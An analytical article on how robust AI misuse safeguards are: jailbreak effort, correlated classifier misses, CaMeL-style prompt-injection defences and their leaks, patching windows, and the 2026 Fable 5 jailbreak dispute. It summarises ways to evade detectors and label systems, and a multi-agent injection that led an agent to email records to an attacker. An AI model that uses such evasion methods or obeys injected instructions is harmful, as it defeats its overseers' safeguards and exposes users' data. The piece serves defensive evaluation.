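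AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get one system to answer requests about biological misuse, and over 7 hours for another system released six months later. AISI describes this as a fortyfold increase in effort, but the comparison involves only one attack on each system. The first attack was quick because it used a public jailbreak, and the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The second system required a new jailbreak, so part of the difference is the time the experts spent developing one. The change is still an improvement, since the known attack no longer worked.

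Jailbreak times also vary widely within a single product. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had concentrated their defences on biology. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AISI found that more capable models were not much harder to attack. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the effort a company put into its safeguards mattered more.

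Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the attackers as much as on the guardrail. AISI's experts have practised on many systems and expect a novice would take far longer, so their 7 hours are not directly comparable with the 30 hours a bounty participant reported. A developer who wants to know whether a guardrail has improved should have the same team attack both versions in random order, with the same tools and questions. Even then, the team will have learned something from the first version before it attacks the second.

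### Better tools lower the price

Measuring an attack in hours of effort makes sense only if people do most of the work. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, others can use it with only queries and a little setup. The effort needed to break a guardrail can therefore fall sharply even if the guardrail doesn't change. Davies reports that over two years of testing, attackers developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders made progress.

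A guardrail's developer may not know that a new attack tool exists, and has no remedy for it comparable to lengthening a cipher's key to offset cheaper computing.

Publishing a jailbreak can reduce the effort of an attack even further, because only the first attacker has to discover it. For later attackers, the effort depends on how quickly the jailbreak spreads and how quickly the developer blocks it.

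## What other safeguards add to the guarantee

When attacks become easier, a developer can put other safeguards around the classifier. If those safeguards stop attacks that the classifier misses, or limit the damage, the developer can make a stronger security claim about the whole system than about the classifier alone. The most obvious addition is a second classifier.

### Two detectors that each miss 1%

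Suppose that a second detector reads every exchange too, with the same 1% miss rate and 0.5% false positive rate as the example detector, and the system blocks whatever either one flags. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1% of 1%, or one attack in 10,000. In general, if the detectors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

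m₁m₂ + ρ·√( m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂) )

When misses are rare, the first term is tiny, so even a weak correlation removes most of the gain.

| Relation between the two detectors' misses | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 0.11% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Both miss exactly the same attacks | 1% |
| An attacker has found one prompt that both miss and reuses it | 100% |

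Detectors trained on similar data are likely to have correlated misses. For example, if neither was trained on many attacks in Welsh, both may miss the same Welsh prompts.

An attacker who optimises against both detectors may not need 10,000 attempts, even if the detectors' misses are independent. Suppose it takes about 100 attempts per detector to find a trick that gets past it, and one prompt can contain both tricks. An attacker who can work on one detector at a time then needs about 200 attempts. Working on them separately is easier if the system reveals which detector blocked a prompt, so the system should give the same response whichever one did.

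The two classifiers' false positives add up, so together they would wrongly block up to 1% of harmless exchanges, unless the developer raised the thresholds and accepted missing more harmful ones.

### Measured combinations

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on an AI agent's actions miss the same cases. The checks should have blocked 560 of the test actions, such as deleting a production database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. The correlation between their errors was about 0.43. Pairs of judges from different companies did no better.

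A judge combined with a fixed set of 174 text-matching rules did much better. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but the combination missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The sample is too small to establish independence, and the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection they weren't written for. Yang also found that a detector's own accuracy is a poor predictor of how much it adds to a combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate by about a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

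No attacker adapted to these checks, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use an adaptive attacker, an automated search for jailbreaks. They ran it on 100 harmful requests against Vicuna-7B, an old open model that rarely refuses, and tested seven safeguards. The search succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguards. One of the seven, a guard classifier, cut this to 3% by itself, and all seven together cut it to 2%. The one-point difference could easily be chance. On harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, the guard classifier alone refused 26%, while all seven safeguards together refused 83%.

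Without the guard classifier, attacks on the other six safeguards combined succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked each safeguard separately. All six failed on 47% of requests, which would predict the same success rate against the combination. One likely reason for the gap is that the search for a working attack is partly random, so a request could count as safe because one of the six separate searches happened to fail. An attacker facing the combined safeguards needs only one successful search. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than the stronger safeguard in it.

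The guard classifier's 3% comes from only one attack. A different automated attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget got past it on 19% of requests. Stacking filters is still reasonable, and Timm and colleagues recommend combining input and output filters with monitors of the model's reasoning and activations. But the developer has to attack the combined system to learn how much protection it provides.

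### CaMeL

Some defences against prompt injection don't try to recognise attacks at all. The best known is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no documents. It writes a short program that opens the notes, gets a summary and emails it to the colleague.
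2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes in a variable. The planning model never sees their contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It might refuse, for instance, to email private notes to someone without permission to read them.

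An injection hidden in the notes can make the summary false, but it can't add a step that emails a stranger, because the planning model has already written the program. Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity. If the interpreter works correctly, the property holds for any wording of the injection and any number of attempts. In a security game where the attacker wins only by making the agent take a step outside the plan, ε would be zero with no limit on t or q.

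CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens, according to figures collected in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The drop in completed tasks can be much larger. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 37.5% of tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. The policies were so strict that they made many tasks impossible.

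### What CaMeL leaves open

The plan can contain choices that depend on untrusted data, so an attacker can still steer the agent from one permitted branch to another. An attacker can also corrupt the data that a permitted step uses. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file that the attacker has replaced, the agent will pay the attacker without departing from the plan. Debenedetti and colleagues place this case outside their threat model.

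The labels can fail too. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak:

- CaMeL labels a variable as secret if a secret condition makes the program change it, but not if the condition makes the program leave it alone. An unchanged variable can therefore reveal the secret without carrying its label.
- When the policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again. Whether an attempt gets blocked may reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

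CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its labels stop every leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's use of Python makes such a proof hard to obtain.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference. Roughly, changing a secret doesn't affect what an outsider sees, except perhaps by affecting whether the program finishes. A program can override the labels for untrusted data only with an explicit instruction that an auditor can find, and doing so doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the details in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The proof doesn't cover this case, because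 the agent would have to judge whether the file's contents were suspicious, which is a task for a classifier.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves a guarantee for a simpler rule. Before an agent first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could call. The content and order of its messages then reveal no more to an attacker than those of an agent that never obeys injections. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, at a time that doesn't depend on any secret. But an agent that loses the tool for sending email can't answer the emails it reads. Asking the user for approval avoids this, but the user has to approve the exact message. If the approval covers whatever the agent sends next, an injection can use it to send private data.

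Guarantees for single agents don't automatically extend to teams of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One fetched records of job applicants from a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. An injection in the database reached the third agent inside the coordinator's instructions. The third agent trusted those instructions as if they came from its user and emailed the records to the attacker. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a test with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

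These attacks were not adapted to multi-CaMeL, so its design is better evidence of its security than the 0.0% result. The drop in completed tasks seems to shrink as models improve. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it for those two by less than one additional point.

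*CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with rules about whole runs, such as requiring that something eventually happen, which CaMeL's checks on individual calls can't express. Progent only checks each tool call against a list of permissions, without separating the plan from the data. Narisetty and colleagues criticize researchers for testing most of these systems only on fixed sets of attacks. In their own small test with a weak model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack did no better.

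### When the attacker is the user

CaMeL relies on the user being more trustworthy than the author of a document. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the untrusted text is the request itself, and the planning model would read it and write a plan to carry it out. Labels don't help, because the user is entitled to see the answer, and the harm comes from what the user does with it outside the system. Villa and colleagues point out a similar weakness in Progent, where the user's prompts can make the permissions too loose.

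Even honest users weaken the guarantee if someone tricks them into pasting an attacker's text into a request, because the system then treats that text as trusted. In both cases the developer must again rely on a classifier or the model's own refusals to judge the content.

Access control is a cruder safeguard against jailbreaks. A company can offer detailed help with virology only to laboratories whose identity it has checked, and remove that ability from the public model. Jailbreaking the public model then can't extract the information it lacks. However, models often learn dangerous material along with useful material, and a checked customer may still be malicious or lose control of an account.

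### How long a bypass stays useful

A developer that can't prevent every jailbreak can try to make each one useless soon after someone finds it. Closing an account stops one attacker, as long as that person can't easily open another. To stop everyone who has the jailbreak, the developer has to notice it and change the guardrail.

Offline monitoring examines conversations after they have happened, so it can help detect attacks but can't stop the attacker from getting the answers. It can use a large model that would be too slow to run before each answer, and it can compare many conversations from one account, which may reveal a harmful request split into harmless parts. The theorem about time-lock puzzles doesn't apply to a monitor with enough time to solve them.

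*Rapid Response* (2024) studies how to retrain a guardrail from a few examples of a new jailbreak, partly by generating many variations of them. It lists three conditions for this to prevent real misuse: the developer has to find new jailbreaks before attackers exploit them, update the system quickly and use a method that also stops variants. The last condition matters because, as Timm and colleagues note, companies block the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks, but attackers can reuse the underlying technique in a new prompt. A patch that stops only the original prompt therefore hardly shortens the time that the technique remains useful.

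*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could test patching. In its example, the developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours. A red team with a universal jailbreak could submit many prepared requests in that time, while a real attacker would need to stop and act on the answers. The developer therefore also retrains during the test whenever a red-teamer has had N requests answered, where N is the most a real attacker could use in a day. Because red teams may rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can also make many variations of an existing one and give each to a different red-teamer. The developer can then measure how quickly the system recovers without having to wait for new jailbreaks to be found.

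### Claims about expected harm

Patching lets a developer make a claim that stays true after someone finds a bypass. Suppose that attackers find λ new bypasses a month, each works for T days on average, and attackers get h harmful answers a day from a working bypass. The expected number of harmful answers a month is

λ · T · h

If a new bypass appears every two months, keeps working for three days and yields 20 harmful answers a day, the expected total is 0.5 × 3 × 20 = 30 harmful answers a month. Someone who looks for a working bypass on a random day would find one in circulation about 5% of the time.

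Cutting T to one day would reduce the expected number to 10, and may be much easier than cutting λ by the same factor. It is also easier to confirm, because a developer can measure patching times from its own records instead of paying for a very large red-team test.

T must be measured from the first misuse, even for bypasses the developer is slow to notice. Suppose monitoring finds nine bypasses in ten, and these last three days each, while the tenth lasts 100 days. The average T is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.7 days. Patching the nine within one day instead of three would lower the average only to 10.9 days, while finding the tenth sooner would help far more.

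A short exposure time protects best against projects that need many answers over weeks, but does little when one answer is enough or one injected instruction leaks a password. Average exposure time can also understate the worst case, since a patient group could collect several bypasses and use them all in one weekend. The claim is therefore a forecast based on past attackers, and a more determined attacker could prove it wrong.

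To support the forecast, a developer would need to record when each bypass first worked, when staff noticed it and when variants of it stopped working. Searching old logs for the same technique would show when the bypass first worked and how many harmful answers it produced. The developer would also need to estimate how many bypasses nobody noticed. To make this estimate, red-teamers could use some bypasses in the live service without warning the monitoring staff, and count how many the staff find.

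Another method estimates how many bypasses remain unknown by comparing the bypasses found by two sources. If monitoring finds 20 bypasses, outside researchers report 10, and 8 are on both lists, then monitoring found 80% of the ones the researchers reported. If it also found 80% of all bypasses, there are 25 in total. The two lists together contain 22, so three remain unknown. This assumes the two sources find bypasses independently. If both tend to find the conspicuous ones, more than three remain unknown.

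## What developers claim and what a complete claim would say

A developer may measure a guardrail carefully but publish only a percentage or a comparison with an earlier product. Customers and governments then have to work out what the developer has promised. This happened in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after someone got past its guardrails, and Anthropic responded with a new classifier and a figure of "over 99%".

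### The Fable 5 episode

On June 9, Anthropic released the same model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos went to a small group of trusted partners who defend critical software, while Fable was open to anyone. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It added that the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

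On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

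Anthropic objected the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the technique had revealed only minor flaws. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

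These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers very little help. They are weaker evidence about the technique, which might have revealed something more dangerous when used on other software. The government also had reason for concern regardless of the answers' value, because Fable's safeguards had failed to block a type of use that, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* points out, they were supposed to block.

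The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the behaviour in the report, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the phrase to the researchers, but it comes from Anthropic's summary of their view. The phrase also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had just bypassed, so it can't mean that the safeguards stop every attack.

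### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic wrote that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This figure measures how often the classifier stops a known attack that it had learned to stop, and does not show how well it would stop a new one. The classifier may still block more than one prompt, because Anthropic aimed it at the behaviour that Amazon had unlocked.

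Even for that technique, Anthropic did not give the number of cases behind the figure. A tester needs 299 attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts. It is also unclear whether a case is a new request or another attempt at the same one. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 139 times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

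Anthropic adds that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This is a separate claim about harm, and it needs its own evidence. If it is correct, the technique produces hardly any true bypasses.

The company did not present the figure as a general guarantee. In the same announcement, it wrote that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". In its June 12 statement, it predicted that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

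Anthropic says it aims to make universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This claim concerns attack cost and exposure time, and it depends on monitoring. Anthropic therefore keeps customers' Fable traffic for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. The deletion limits what staff can learn about a bypass they notice late. If attackers have used it for 100 days, the logs will show only the last 30, and the company may underestimate how long bypasses stay useful.

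The report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak also depends on how the term is defined. At launch, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or harness that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. That is stricter than the criterion Cunningham and colleagues set for a high-risk vulnerability. A stricter definition of a successful attack makes it easier for a developer to report that nobody succeeded.

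### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are routine for security professionals with permission and criminal without it.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, mostly help defenders.
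- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

For Fable 5, the classifiers should block everything in the first two groups. The safety margin extends blocking to a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose the example detector's scores follow the two bell curves used earlier, and an attacker can disguise a request well enough to lower its score by two standard deviations. The detector then misses 37% of attacks instead of 1%. If the developer widens the margin by lowering the threshold one standard deviation, the detector misses only 9% of these disguised attacks, but its false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 5.8%. If the attacker can lower the score by four standard deviations, the detector misses 75% even with the wider margin. A margin is therefore a little like a certificate's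 radius, except that nobody has proved how far a disguise can move the score.

Anthropic also argues for the margin on the grounds that many jailbreaks are narrow, so they may unlock only requests inside it, which are unlikely to do harm. The company says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 were of this kind. Most jailbreaks may well be, but an attacker can cross the whole margin at once with a prompt that makes a seriously harmful request look plainly safe.

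The safety margin causes some honest users' harmless requests to be blocked. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to honest users and not a false positive rate. It is also a share of sessions, not requests. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

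An average also doesn't show which users are affected most. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biology student could hardly use it for coursework, while a historian might never notice the classifiers. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It also checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement includes no figure for any change in the miss rate.

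The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

### A definition of harm that changes with the date

Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. It did not intend to block all vulnerability discovery, because defenders need to find vulnerabilities too. The harm predicate therefore depends on what other models can do. A classifier can't determine that from the conversation, and the correct classification may change whenever someone releases a better model.

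This helps explain the dispute in June. The government and Anthropic could have agreed on every fact in Amazon's report and still disagreed about whether the attacker had won. Amazon won if the goal was to find any vulnerability, but apparently not if the goal was to find one that other models could not. Anthropic published its detailed list of what the classifiers should block only after Fable had returned.

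The boundary has since moved again. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, all users can now have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Less than three months earlier, a technique that got Fable to find vulnerabilities had led to export controls. The safeguards otherwise aim to block the same risky exchanges as before. Anthropic widened the safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A wider margin can coexist with fewer false positives if the new classifier better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

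### Grading a jailbreak after someone finds it

In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is meant to let companies and governments describe how serious a jailbreak is in the same terms. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with existing tools | It speeds up even experts considerably |
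| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers may not lower the final level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair exists.

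Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this rule, Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything it unlocked.

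The scale would have been useful in June, but it can't bound the chance of a bypass because reviewers can only score jailbreaks they already have. A guardrail that nobody has attacked has no scores, and one with twenty low-level reports may be stronger than one with none. Discoverability comes closest to a probability, but it measures how easily attackers can obtain a technique that the reviewers already know, and it can change suddenly if a secret technique leaks.

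A developer could still build the scale into a security claim by counting an attack as successful only if it reaches a given level. For example, it could claim that an attacker with 10,000 queries has at most a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak at CJS-3 or above. Anthropic takes a small step in this direction by reporting that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks at the three levels from low to high, and it specifies no attacker budget or probability.

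### How others word their claims

Developers often compare a new safeguard with their own earlier ones. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 had its "most robust safety stack to date", as the Center for AI Safety reported. Anthropic wrote that tests showed Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model released before. Such claims can be true even if both the old and new safeguards are weak, so they are more informative when they include a measurement. In one internal test, an automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media, though most of the tasks were simple.

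Some developers admit that adaptive attackers may get through, including Meta, in its model card for Prompt Guard 2, and Kramár and colleagues, in their paper on probes for Google's Gemini. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not sell detectors, warned in December 2025 that it may never be possible to fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised organisations to limit the damage an attack can do. These warnings are more informative to a buyer than superlatives, but none includes a number the buyer could use for planning.

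### From red-team effort to risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes how a developer could build one by using a red team's results to estimate the harm that real attackers would do. The developer first measures how much effort the red team needs to get harmful requests answered. It then feeds this measurement into a model of how many people would attempt an attack, how much effort they would put in and how much the AI system would help them.

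A simplified version shows how the argument works. Suppose 200 people a year would like a model's help with a certain kind of attack, and a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find. If 10% of them are willing to spend that long, and the model's help turns failure into success for 2% of those who get it, the guarded model causes

200 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.4

additional successful attacks a year. If a new tool then cuts the time to one hour, and 80% are willing to spend that, the number rises to 3.2.

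A red team can measure only one of these figures, the hours. The number of attackers, their patience and the value of the model's help come largely from expert judgement, and an error in any of them changes the result proportionally. If the red team was less skilled than real attackers, the hours are wrong too. Still, a critic can dispute each figure separately, which is impossible with a phrase like "extraordinarily strong". The developer can also repeat the calculation when red teams get faster and tighten the safeguards if the result is too high.

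By the same calculation, a guardrail can be good enough for one model and inadequate for the next. If a more capable model helped 10% of attackers succeed instead of 2%, an unchanged guardrail would let through five times as much harm.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that developers can never reduce the risks of AI to zero but can make them very small. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

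Anthropic gives something up by pausing releases, which makes the pause more convincing than a warning in a model card. But the passage doesn't define the standard, so outsiders can't tell from it how much the classifiers must improve before releases resume. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture may be able to find out, because Anthropic has given them "employee-like access". They could check measurements that the company doesn't want attackers to see.

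### The fields of a complete claim

To rely on the four numbers of the security game (t, q, ε and f), a customer needs other information as well. The table lists what a complete claim would contain and compares it with Anthropic's "over 99%" statement.

| Field | What a developer should state | The "over 99%" statement |
|---|---|---|
| Protected system and version | Model, classifier version and threshold | Fable 5 with its new classifier; version and threshold missing |
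| Harm predicate | The rule for deciding that an attacker has won | The behaviour in Amazon's report; no rule for when an answer is detailed enough to help |
| Attacker's access and skill | What attackers see and know, and how experienced they are | Missing |
| Budget | Queries, time and money | Missing |
| Success bound | Highest chance of a bypass within the budget, with a confidence level | Under 1% of cases for one technique; number of cases and confidence level missing |
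| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests blocked, on a stated kind of traffic | "More often" in coding and debugging; rate missing |
| Evidence | Proof, fixed test set or adaptive attack, and who carried it out | A test of one known technique; CAISI's separate view, as Anthropic reports it |
| Exclusions | Attacks and harms outside the claim | Low-risk defensive work; all other techniques, by implication |
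| Expiry | A date, and the events that end the claim sooner | Missing |

Most of these gaps are excusable in an announcement that a company has fixed one flaw, but they matter if a customer or official mistakes the figure for the probability that Fable 5 will withstand an attack.

For the example detector, a complete claim might read like this:

> From January to March 2027, an experienced red team has at most a 20% chance (95% confidence) of bypassing version 3 of the detector, at threshold 0.8 and in front of model M, within 10,000 queries, one month and $5,000. The team has one ordinary account and sees only the detector's decisions. An attack counts as a bypass only if two of three named experts judge the model's answer harmful under the attached rules. The detector blocks at most 0.7% of ordinary harmless requests. Fourteen independent teams adapted their attacks to the detector, each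 used the whole budget, and none found a bypass. The claim excludes requests split across accounts, and it ends early if we retrain the detector or someone publishes a stronger attack tool.

The 20% bound follows from the fourteen failures, because if each team had a 20% chance of success, all fourteen would fail only about 4% of the time. The fourteen teams' budgets total $70,000. Lowering the bound to 1% in the same way would take 299 teams and about $1.5 million, and a bound of one in a million would take about three million teams. The teams also have to resemble the attackers in the claim, since fourteen failures by students would be little evidence about professionals.

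The claim's expiry date has to be soon. Within two months of Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had changed its safeguards for both cybersecurity and biology, so the launch tests no longer applied to the guardrail in use. A claim may also lapse without any change to the product, because attackers have better tools or because other models have caught up and changed what counts as harm.

Publishing the exclusions shows attackers where to look, although by Kerckhoffs's principle the bound should hold even if attackers know them. Developers have a stronger reason to stay vague, which is commercial. "At most a 20% chance of a bypass" sounds much worse than "blocked in over 99% of cases", even though it is a much stronger guarantee, and the first company to publish such a bound could lose customers to a rival that publishes only the percentage. A shared standard that required every company to fill in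 the same fields would remove that disadvantage. The companies drafting the severity scale could add those fields to it.
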